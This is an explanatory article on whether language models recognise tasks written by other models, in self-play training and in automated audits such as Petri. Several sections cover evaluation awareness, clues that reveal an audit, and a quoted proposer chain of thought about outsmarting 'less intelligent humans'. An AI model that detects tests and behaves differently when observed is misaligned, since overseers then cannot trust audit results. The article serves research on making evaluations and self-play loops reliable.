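# Whether language models recognise tasks written by another language model

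## How one model writes tasks for another, and what recognising them would mean

Language models increasingly work on tasks written by other language models. In self-play training, a proposer model writes tasks, a solver model attempts them, and both learn from the results. In an automated audit, an auditor model invents a situation and plays it out with a target model so that researchers can see how the target behaves. In red-team training, which combines elements of both, an attacker model writes harmful or misleading prompts and a defender model learns to handle them safely.

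Whether a model can tell where its task came from could matter in both self-play training and audits. In self-play, a solver that had merely learned its proposer's habits could score well in training without getting much better at anything else. In an audit, a target that recognised the test might behave better than it would with real users. No published study seems to have tested such recognition directly in a self-play solver. Most of the evidence comes from audits and from research on whether models recognise who wrote a text, and how far it applies to self-play depends on how the self-play and audit loops differ.

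### Self-play, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on small Python puzzles. Each puzzle has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. One round runs roughly like this:

1. The proposer receives six earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. It returns a program and an input.
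2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. It throws the puzzle away if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver gets the puzzle with a part missing. It has to predict the output, or find an input that would produce a given output. In a variant, it has to reconstruct the whole program from half of the input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer.
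4. The interpreter checks the answer. The solver earns a reward for a correct one, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds.
5. Both rewards update the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

In many subjects, a code interpreter can't determine the correct answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the solver answer each maths question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with that vote. *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the vote with a judge model.

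The loops also differ in whether the proposer and solver share weights, which affects whether a solver could be said to recognise "itself". In *Absolute Zero* they do, so the solver's puzzles come from the same network under a different instruction. Some of those puzzles come from an earlier stage of training, because the software reuses old ones when a batch runs short. In *R-Zero* the proposer and solver start as copies of one base model and then train separately, with each frozen while the other trains. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) alternates in the same way. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses shared weights for coding and two separate models for theorem proving. When the weights are shared, training only the solver still changes the tasks the proposer writes.

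The solver gets the task and some standard instructions, but never the proposer's instructions or reasoning. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's instructions describe the puzzle as "meant to be an I.Q. test" for a "test subject". Neither phrase appears in the solver's instructions, although those for reconstructing a program mention that the final code will be used to evaluate the response. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tell their proposer to write something that should "stress-test the agent", and to leak no hints. The same model then acts as solver and receives only the query. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes each problem in words, in mathematics and in code, but the solver receives only the version in words.

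So a solver can only recognise what is in the task itself. Here, a trace is any regularity in a task that comes from its author. Traces can be stylistic, such as wording, variable names and layout, or strategic, such as how hard the tasks are or where the traps are placed. One sample task from Kuba and colleagues, after 500 rounds of training, is a question about Montessori classrooms. A sample from round 1,500 calls for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. A reader who saw many such tasks might well guess that their author gains when the solver fails.

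Zhao and colleagues noticed that their proposer's programs were full of comments, and in early runs they removed these to make the puzzles harder. Performance fell significantly. They suggest that the comments had served as a communication channel between proposer and solver, carrying hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. They may be right, but the solver need not have recognised the proposer to use those hints, because a comment that explains a line of code helps any reader, whoever wrote it.

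### An automated audit, step by step

The loop of an audit is easiest to follow in Petri, an open-source tool. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. In the running example of Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed is to play a user who does not realise they are near the start of a manic episode, and to see whether the target goes along with the user's plans. The auditor works out a scenario, then writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), declares any tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message in which the user says they have been up for two days and want to empty their savings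 and drive to Nevada.

After the target replies, the auditor writes the next message or, if the target has tried to use tools, makes up their results without running any real code. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something gentler, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of the savings. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of qualities. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) supplied 36 of these by default.

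The target receives the system message, the conversation and the tools, but not the seed, the auditor's plan or the branches the auditor abandoned. Meridian Labs concludes in its documentation that the target has "no signal that the conversation is an audit". That is a fair description of what the software passes along, but it is too strong a claim about the text itself. Anthropic warned at the release that many transcripts contain clues, such as messages dated 2024 in a conversation with a model whose training ran past that date.

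Two extensions from Meridian Labs change how much of the text the auditor invents. *Petri Dish* reduces it by running the target inside a real coding product, with that product's own system prompt and tools. *Petri Bloom* increases it by also generating the seeds from a description of a behaviour, so a person writes only the description.

The auditor and target are usually different models. In the example in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audits GPT-5 mini, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. But a model can also audit itself. Anthropic's pilot paired each of five auditors with each of 14 targets, and GPT-5 was on both lists.

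The larger difference from self-play is that an audit doesn't train any model. An audit gives the target more text in which to notice its auditor's habits, but the target can learn about the auditor only from that conversation. A self-play solver may see only a few lines at a time, but it gets thousands of tasks from the same source, and each can change its weights, so it has more opportunity to absorb the task-writer's habits. The models also differ. The self-play experiments of Zhao, Huang, Kuba and their colleagues used networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights), many of them base models with no training as assistants, while audits mostly examine large commercial assistants. An assistant's remark that a scenario looks staged is therefore weak evidence about what a 7-billion-parameter solver does with a Python puzzle.

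### Five levels of recognition

"The solver recognises the proposer's tasks" could mean several things, some of them trivial. To help distinguish them, consider an invented puzzle in the style of *Absolute Zero*, in which the solver has to predict the output for the input `[3, 4, 7, 10, 5]`.

```python
def f(numbers):
    # Step 1: keep the odd numbers
    kept = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1]
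    # Step 2: sort from largest to smallest
    kept = kept[::-1]
    return kept
```

The comment on step 2 is false. The code under it reverses the list without sorting it, so the correct answer is `[5, 7, 3]`. A solver that trusts the comment will answer `[7, 5, 3]`.

| Level | What the solver represents | What it might do or write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiarity | Nothing about an author | It gets this puzzle right more often than an equally hard one in an unfamiliar layout. Its reasoning traces the code and mentions nobody. |
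| 2. Machine authorship | A machine wrote this | "The numbered comments look auto-generated." |
| 3. Particular author | Which model wrote it, possibly itself | "This is how I would lay out a function." |
| 4. Purpose | The task exists for training, for a test or as an attack | "Nobody needs this function. Someone wants to know whether I read the code or the comment." |
| 5. Adaptive opponent | The author changes its tasks in response to the solver | "The traps used to be in the code. Now that I trace code carefully, they are in the comments." |

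Saying that a solver "represents" an author means only that its output or internal activity carries information about that author. It does not imply that the solver has experience or understanding.

A solver that practises on one proposer's puzzles will get better at them, just as people get better at the crossword in their usual newspaper. A higher success rate alone therefore never shows more than familiarity. Claiming a higher level of recognition requires evidence that bears on the author in particular.

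The levels are not cumulative either. A solver could infer a task's purpose without realising that a machine wrote it, since an exam question is recognisable as one whoever wrote it. This may have happened in Anthropic's audits. When the auditor cast the target as an agent inside an AI company, the target occasionally wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. Those scenarios included documents full of discussion about AI safety and evaluations, and Anthropic suspects that the documents prompted the idea. If so, the target reached level 4 mainly through the subject matter rather than the auditor's prose.

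Level 4 also groups together purposes that call for different responses. A defender that detects an attack should become more careful, whereas a target that detects a test should ideally not change its behaviour. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. The evaluation-awareness rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) classes a model as likely aware of a test if it remarks that someone means to "red team" or "trick" it. This is a reasonable way to catch suspicion of any sort, but the resulting count does not distinguish models that suspect a test from models that suspect an attack.

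In self-play, the solver does face an adaptive opponent, because the proposer's reward depends on the solver's results. But the solver has little chance to notice this. In *R-Zero*, the proposer does not change while the solver trains, and the solver receives each question alone, with no record of earlier ones. The level 5 remark about where the traps used to be would be startling from such a solver, which could have learned the pattern only through its weights, over many rounds of training. A target in an audit can notice adaptation more easily, since the auditor's follow-up messages visibly respond to its answers. Rollback removes much of this evidence by deleting from the target's context the failed attempts that would have shown the auditor changing its approach.

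### Ability, speech and action

At every level above familiarity, ability is distinct from inclination. A solver may be able to pick out machine-written puzzles when asked, but never mention that they are machine-written while solving them. Direct questions measure the ability, so testing for the inclination requires observing the solver in ordinary work, when nobody has asked.

The usual score for ability is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

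$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

Suppose a solver rates how likely it is that a machine wrote each of six puzzles. The three machine-written puzzles get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three human-written ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one machine puzzle and one human puzzle, the machine puzzle scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

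AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six were divided by ten, it would still be 0.89, but every score would be below 0.1, and the solver would presumably call all six puzzles human if asked for a yes or no. A solver can therefore have a good AUROC and still give useless yes-or-no answers. The result also depends on which human puzzles are used for comparison. A closed self-play loop contains none, because the proposer writes every task, so a researcher has to bring them in from outside. If they differ from the proposer's puzzles in topic or length, the solver can score well just by noticing that difference.

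The detector can also be a model other than the target. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a realism win rate, which is how often a judge model picks an audit transcript over a real one as more realistic. Another audit measure, P(eval), is the share of probe questions on which a judge model labels a transcript an evaluation. Both measure what a judge can tell from the text, and the target may be better or worse at recognising an evaluation.

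A model that recognises a task may also say so or stay silent. Petri's judge scores each transcript for evaluation awareness, and the lowest score means the judge found no sign of suspicion in what the target did or wrote. A target that noticed the clues but gave no sign of it would get the same score as one that missed them. A judge can also see suspicion where there is none, especially with code, where "let me test this" is a common remark. The *Value Leakage* rubric tells its judge that the word "test" does not always count as a sign of suspicion.

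A solver can recognise a task's origin without acting on it. It could write that the comment on step 2 looks like a trap and then answer `[7, 5, 3]` anyway. Another solver could trace the code line by line, as it does with all code, and get `[5, 7, 3]` without suspecting a trap. Anthropic expected that evaluation awareness had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look slightly better than it should in the most far-fetched audit scenarios. This is a claim about behaviour, and the pilot did not test it. Testing it would mean changing whether the model recognises the scenario as an evaluation, keeping the scenario otherwise the same, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

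## Finding the traces a proposer leaves in its tasks

A solver sees only the finished task, so checking a self-play loop starts with finding the marks the proposer leaves in its tasks. Some marks follow from the proposer's reward, and anyone who knows the formula can predict them without reading any tasks. Others come from the instructions, the surrounding software or the model's own tendencies, and finding them requires reading the tasks.

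### How the reward shapes the tasks

Most proposer rewards depend on how often the solver succeeds. If a solver gets a puzzle right in two of eight attempts, its success rate $p$ is 0.25.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer with one minus the success rate, except that a puzzle the solver always or never gets right earns nothing:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

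The example earns 0.75. A puzzle that the solver gets right four times in eight earns 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.875, but the proposer earns nothing if all eight attempts fail, as they usually will on a very hard puzzle. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is $c$, and the attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward is $(1-c) - (1-c)^8$, which peaks when $c$ is about 0.26. The example is therefore close to ideal, and Zhao and colleagues' description of the reward as highest for moderate difficulty is fair for eight attempts. With 64 attempts the peak moves to about 0.06, so simply measuring the success rate more carefully would push the proposer towards much harder puzzles.

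Kuba and colleagues use the negative of the solver's mean reward in *Language Self-Play*:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = -V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward for the $j$-th of $G$ answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the example earns −0.25. A task with a negative reward can still be reinforced, because training compares each task with the rest of its batch. If the batch averages $V = 0.5$, the example is 0.25 ahead. An impossible task would be 0.5 ahead, so this formula alone favours impossible tasks over all others.

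The tasks in *Language Self-Play* are mostly open-ended requests, which a separate reward model scores. Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". In one common case, the solver answered most queries in Python. Their full version therefore adds a quality score to both players' rewards. The original model gives each exchange this score, out of seven, based partly on whether the request is clear and specific. But a clear request can still be impossible. Their sample task from round 1,000 calls for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, even though the proposer's instructions forbid requests that a language model can't carry out.

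Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model nothing but a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and trained it both to write problems and to solve them. As in *R-Zero*, the most common of the solver's $N$ answers to a problem counts as correct. If $m$ answers match that one, the proposer's reward is:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 < m < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

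(Their printed formula has $0 < m$, which is always true because the most common answer matches itself, but in describing their experiments they treat a problem as too hard when every answer is different.) In the example, the proposer earns 1 because the two right answers agree and the other six don't match them. It would also earn 1 if those six all gave the same wrong answer, and training would then push the solver towards that answer. In coding, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. The approach still worked on the topics Chen and colleagues tried. For instance, accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%.

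A reward can also be highest for tasks of medium difficulty. One such reward is the variance of the solver's scores, which is $p(1-p)$ when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. It is 0.1875 for the example and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the solver is right half the time. *J-Zero* uses the same idea to pick tasks for the solver, keeping those on which the judge's scores have the largest standard deviation. It cites a proof that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on how much training on that task should help.

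| Reward | Right 0 times in 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Language Self-Play*, without the quality score | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| *Self-Questioning Language Models* | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0 |

The entries are comparable only within a row. *Absolute Zero* and *Language Self-Play* both compare each reward with an average before updating the proposer, so a task's effect on the update depends on how far its reward is above or below those of other tasks. Where an entry is "0 or 1", the value depends on whether any of the wrong answers agree.

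The reward in *R-Zero* also peaks in the middle, but it depends on how much the answers agree. The proposer earns $\min(s, 1-s)$ minus a penalty for repetition, where $s$ is the share of answers in the largest matching group. In the example, $\min(s, 1-s)$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on how the six wrong answers split.

Several later systems reward difficulty and deal with impossible tasks separately. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a third of the proposer's reward on one minus the average score a judge model gives the answers, and another third on the judge's rating of the question, which includes whether it is solvable. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write a hint with each task and rewards it by how much the hint helps. If the hint raises the solver's score from 0.25 to 0.75, the proposer earns 0.5. An impossible task earns nothing,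 because the hint makes no difference. This reward should favour tasks that need one missing insight, which a hint can supply. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* mostly rewards structure. A valid problem earns more if its constraints share variables, so the proposer's problems are likely to be unusually tangled.

It is less clear how much the reward matters in practice. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the solver's average benchmark score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they instead kept the training but removed the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt, the score fell to 43.8. These scores measure what the solver learned rather than the puzzles themselves, but they suggest that the prompt may leave at least as strong a trace in the puzzles as the reward does.

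### What a solver could learn from the selection

A solver that trains on such tasks could in principle learn to expect that every task has an answer. It could also learn to expect tasks about as hard as it can manage, so that an answer that seems obvious deserves more suspicion than usual.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) made the best measurements of difficulty in *R-Diverse*, a modified version of *R-Zero*. They sampled 200 questions from the proposer in each of five rounds, used GPT-4o's answers as the correct ones, and tested solvers from every stage of training. The solver that each proposer had trained against got between 47% and 50.5% of that proposer's questions right. The base model, which had no self-play training, got 47.5% of the first round's questions right and 39% of the fifth's. So the questions were getting harder at about the same pace as the solver improved.

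That is a strong regularity, but a solver that gets one question at a time can't easily notice it. Human exams also commonly include questions that half of all candidates get wrong. The sign of a proposer is that the difficulty adjusts to this particular solver from round to round.

Whether all the solver's training tasks are solvable depends on the filter as well as the reward. *Absolute Zero* keeps any puzzle whose program runs properly, even if the proposer got no reward for it. Every puzzle its solver sees therefore has a correct answer, though the solver may not be able to find it. *J-Zero* rewards the proposer most for tasks on which every response scores badly, but scores on those tasks tend to vary little, so the filter should remove many of them before the solver trains.

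The case for suspecting traps is weaker. A trap lowers the success rate, but so does a long calculation, and a formula that contains only $p$ doesn't distinguish between them. The sample problems in *Self-Questioning Language Models* got harder through more complicated arithmetic, and none of them is deceptive. At the start the proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189. After ten steps it had added a multiplication and a division, and after twenty it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, where the division no longer gives a whole number.

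The wrong answers would help to distinguish tasks that mislead the solver from tasks that are just laborious. If six out of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the task is probably misleading, whereas if those six give different wrong answers, it is more likely just laborious. The solver could also repeat a wrong answer because of a misconception it already had, so someone should still read the task.

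### Names, comments and templates

Some of the most obvious traces have little to do with the proposer. The instructions in *Absolute Zero* require the main function to be called `f`, put all imports at the top, forbid random numbers, dates and printing, and ban a list of words even in comments. The software then cuts anything after the function's final return statement. Because the researchers chose this format, the puzzles will share these features whichever model writes them. The proposer in *Language Self-Play* can also receive a template to copy and fill in. Even so, two of the three sample tasks that Kuba and colleagues print open with "Follow these steps" or "Follow the instructions" and then list neither steps nor instructions. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but someone with the full set of tasks could count how many have this flaw.

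Comments are more likely to carry the model's own habits. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* used them to explain its code or to make notes to itself while writing. Zhao and colleagues report a "significant performance drop" after they removed the comments, but give no figure. They attribute the drop to the loss of useful hints.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues also removed variables that gave away the answer, which some programs declared outside the main function. Performance on the self-play tasks dropped. They suggest that the proposer may have learned badly because its reward depended on an edited puzzle that it never saw. The same mismatch could explain part of the drop from removing comments, in which case comments helped the solver less than they seemed to. In the final system, they removed comments and outside variables only from the seed puzzles and left both in puzzles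 from later rounds.

Misleading names are another trace. One puzzle in *Absolute Zero*, for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, checks whether a word begins with "code". It stores the string "code" in a variable called `curr_index`, which isn't an index, and ends with a length check that can't change the result. Given the word "cookie", the solver first dismissed the variable as irrelevant, then claimed that it held "codecandide", and finally gave the right answer, False. The odd name seems more likely to be carelessness by a small model than a deliberate trap, and the solver's reasoning contains no hint that it suspected either.

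The proposer's role can leave a trace in its tasks even when the proposer and solver share the same weights. Zhao and colleagues had the solver reconstruct programs from examples of their behaviour, then compared the results with the proposer's originals. On a measure of how hard code is to follow, the originals scored 0.27 points higher on average. This gap is small, since a plain `if` statement typically adds a whole point. But one network wrote both versions, so the difference can't come from using different models. It most likely arises because the proposer is instructed to write tasks that require long, multi-step reasoning.

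The most quoted passage in *Absolute Zero* is also about the proposer. At step 132 of training, the Llama-based model wrote in its reasoning that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function to keep other machine learning models guessing. It said the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report seeing several worrying chains of thought from this model.

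The passage is alarming to find in a training log, but it may be little more than an exaggerated paraphrase of the model's instructions, which were to write an intelligence test that would be hard for its "test subject". At most, it shows an adversarial intention in the proposer's text. It isn't evidence about recognition, because the solver receives the puzzle without the reasoning. A reader could look for the intention in the finished code, where "convoluted" can be measured by features such as deeper nesting and more unused variables.

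### The same problem in new words

A proposer may also write the same few problems again and again. The designers of self-play systems know this, and many penalise repetition. *R-Zero* groups the questions in a batch by how many runs of words they share, and each question loses reward in proportion to the size of its group:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times \frac{\text{questions in the same group}}{\text{questions in the batch}}$$

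The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a question in a group of 16 from a batch of 128 would lose 0.125.

Li and colleagues found that this penalty can fall during training while the questions in fact become more repetitive, which they call the "diversity illusion". It has two sources. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can bring back questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only wording, so the proposer can ask for the same calculation about different things. For example, a farm has 10 animals, all chickens or rabbits, with 28 legs between them. A car park has 10 vehicles, all motorbikes or cars, with 28 wheels. The questions share few words, but both come down to

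$$x + y = 10, \qquad 2x + 4y = 28.$$

To catch this, Li and colleagues have a coding model translate each question into a short Python function with generic variable names. A second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. In *R-Diverse*, the proposer loses reward when embeddings are similar to others from the same round or to earlier ones stored in an archive.

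A separate check used GPT-4o to test whether each new question meant the same as any of its three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share of these duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over training in *R-Zero*, whose benchmark scores eventually fell, and dropped from 59% to 53% in *R-Diverse*.

Part of the rise in *R-Zero* may come from the growth of its archive. Each round adds questions, so a new one has more chances to resemble an old one even if the proposer's habits stay the same. Archive growth less easily explains the starting figure of 71%, or the fall in *R-Diverse*, whose archive was also growing. Even in *R-Diverse*, which was built to prevent duplicates, more than half the questions were duplicates.

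Wording may therefore be the wrong feature to check when trying to recognise a proposer's tasks. A penalty on shared words teaches the proposer to vary the features that a quick inspection would pick up, while the underlying calculation stays the same. To avoid a similar problem, *Learning to Optimize* varies the examples in the proposer's prompt so that the model won't settle on, say, manufacturing problems with three constraints. A solver that has met the same calculation in many different word problems could become very quick at it through familiarity alone.

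### Training a classifier to find the traces

Reading samples is a good way to get ideas about traces and a poor way to measure them. The more reliable check is to train a simple classifier to tell the proposer's tasks from human ones, and then see what it relied on. Logistic regression is a sensible choice because its workings are easy to inspect. It multiplies each feature of a task by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

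$$P(\text{proposer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

The $x$'s are features such as comments per ten lines, the $w$'s are their weights, and $b$ is a constant. A weight of 0.7 on comments would mean that each extra comment per ten lines roughly doubles the odds that the proposer wrote the task, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$.

The arithmetic is trivial and nearly all of the difficulty lies in the comparison. For a loop like *Absolute Zero*, the check could go as follows:

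1. Collect the proposer's tasks exactly as the solver received them, from early and late rounds, along with human-written tasks of the same kind.
2. Put both sets in the same format. Rename every main function `f`, move the imports to the top and drop human tasks that use anything the proposer's instructions forbid.
3. Match the sets for topic, length and difficulty. For difficulty, have the same solver make fresh attempts at every task.
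4. Train the classifier on some of the tasks and compute its AUROC on the rest, keeping near-duplicates together on one side of the split.
5. Remove one group of features at a time, such as comments, names or program structure, and retrain. The groups whose removal lowers the AUROC most carry the signal.

Step 3 needs fresh attempts because luck affected the original selection. A loop that keeps tasks with a success rate near one half will also keep some much easier or harder tasks whose first few attempts happened to split evenly between success and failure. In step 4, duplicates like those in *R-Zero* could inflate the classifier's score. If most questions have a near-duplicate, a random split will put copies in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can do well by remembering them.

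Step 5 is safer than reading the weights directly because features are correlated. If the proposer's commented programs are also its longest, the regression may put the weight on either feature, more or less arbitrarily.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the AUROC is 0.98 on the raw tasks, 0.80 after step 2, and 0.62 after the comments are also removed. The first drop would reflect formatting that the researchers themselves had imposed. The second would suggest that the proposer's comments were the main remaining trace, with a weaker one in the code.

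Good human-written tasks are hard to find. The solver may have seen old, public tasks in its original training, which would make them look easier than they are, and a language model may have helped write recent ones. Human-written tasks are still usable despite these problems, but a researcher should try both old and recent ones and see whether the result holds.

A comparison with human tasks also can't show which model left the traces, or why. To test whether they belong to one model, the researcher can give a second model the same instructions and train the classifier to separate the two models' tasks. To test whether they come from the role of proposer, the researcher can ask the original model for ordinary programming exercises and compare those with its self-play puzzles. Comparing early rounds with late ones shows what training has changed. The 0.27-point gap in *Absolute Zero* is a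 reason to compare the exercises with the puzzles, because traces that seem characteristic of a model could easily be its response to an instruction.

Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that the solver uses the trace. The classifier is trained on labelled examples to separate human tasks from the proposer's. A solver in a closed loop is never given a human task to compare with a proposer's, and it is rewarded for correct answers whether or not it can tell them apart. For example, the name `f` might separate the two sets perfectly but not help the solver predict what a program returns.

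A low AUROC isn't conclusive either. A classifier that counted words would miss the repetition in *R-Zero*, which shows up only after someone translates the questions into code. The solver is a far larger network and may respond to patterns that no researcher thought to turn into a feature.

The most useful traces to look for are those that help predict the answer. If 80% of a proposer's true-or-false puzzles were False, for example, a solver could do well without reading any of them, and training would reward it for doing so. Zhao and colleagues measured something similar by recording how often each answer had come up before, and found that the answers became more varied as training went on. Anyone running such a loop can test for these traces with little effort by removing the working code and training a second classifier to predict the answers from the comments, names and layout.

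## Asking a model who wrote a text

A classifier learns to spot a proposer's tasks from labelled examples, which a solver never gets. One way to test what a model can tell without such examples is to show it a text and ask who wrote it. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2024, mostly with summaries, essays and answers, and have reached conflicting conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up the question and scored the replies.

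### Setting up the test

Several authors, including the model being tested, respond to the same prompts. The model then reads the texts in a fresh conversation, so it has no record of writing any of them. It can see one text and answer yes or no to "did you write this?", see a pair and pick its own, or see one text and choose the author from a list.

Models can identify who wrote a text more easily when they see two texts together, because they can compare them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested models on summaries of news articles, shown either in pairs or one at a time, and scores were lower for single summaries. But the order of a pair also affects the answer. Swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged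 the results.

Naming the candidates tells the model what to choose between, but the order of the names can give away the answer. An early version of the prompt in *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) listed two authors' names in the same order as their programs, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone. Shuffling the names separately from the programs prevents this.

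The texts also need controls. Giving every author the same prompts keeps the topic constant. To control for length, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, cut every text to the same number of characters, because if they had cut only the longer ones, the broken-off endings would have been a clue. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, removed answers in which a model named itself or its maker.

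Quality is harder to control than length, which can be matched by trimming. A simple check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, which text is better. If it picks the same texts for both questions, it may be judging quality when asked about authorship.

### Why accuracy misleads

In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote 100 texts each and then judged whether each of the 1,000 texts was their own. Each model saw 100 of its own texts and 900 by others, so a model that always answered "not mine" would score 90% without any ability to recognise its own writing.

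A model with real ability could score lower. Suppose it claims 60 of its own 100 texts and wrongly claims 180 of the other 900. It is right about 60 + 720 texts, an accuracy of 78%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the two kinds of text equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{h + c}{2}$$

Here $h$ is the share of its own texts that the model labels as its own, and $c$ is the share of other authors' texts that it labels as not its own. The hypothetical model scores (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 70%. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" gives 50%.

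Bai and colleagues found an average accuracy of 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, and treat scores below 90% as failure. Accuracy alone doesn't establish failure, as the hypothetical model shows, but the pattern of replies supports their conclusion. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. The lowest score on the longer texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by claiming every text. That score must belong to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that mostly answered "yes" to the longer texts.

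Their second test is more convincing. When the models had to choose the author from all ten names, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time at both lengths, compared with 10% for guessing.

Barkhordar and Thapa found much the same with Python programs. A third of the programs each model saw were its own, so always answering "no" would score 66.7%. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67% across five models and three sets of problems, but balanced accuracy stayed between 49% and 58%. Most of the spread in raw accuracy came from how readily each model said a program was its own.

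Yes-or-no replies can also hide a model's ability to tell who wrote a text. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, asked a language model to distinguish GPT-4o's answers to university exercises from students' answers. When asked whether a machine wrote each program for one exercise, the model answered yes for 5.3% of GPT-4o's programs and 1.2% of the students', a balanced accuracy of 52%. When they asked for a percentage likelihood instead, GPT-4o's programs averaged 80% and the students' about 60%. Their effect size converts to an AUROC of about 0.74, so the model could rank the programs fairly well even though it answered yes far too rarely.

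### Recognition and self-preference

The early results were more encouraging. Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of two other models and of humans with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from those written by humans. After training on pairs from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy.

They mainly wanted to know why models that grade text tend to favour their own. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. They took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference. However, models they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship, so some more general change could be affecting both scores.

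Later work has weakened the case further. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) revisits four influential studies and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty about which answer was right. Familiarity may explain the rest. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that graders favour text they find more predictable, and a model's own text is usually more predictable to it.

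### Picking the better text

Davidson and colleagues based their method on banks' security questions. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers were supposed to help them identify themselves later. All ten then answered the questions without knowing what they were for, and each tried to pick out its own answers.

When Davidson and colleagues asked models to identify their own answers, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models generally chose stronger models' answers, and the pattern hardly changed when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred. The models seem to have been choosing the best answer, so the strongest ones appeared to recognise their own answers because those were often the best.

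In code, the "best" program seems to be the long, well-documented one. Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of solutions to the same short Python problem. Some of their results:

| Model asked | Other author | Own solution is longer | Picks its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
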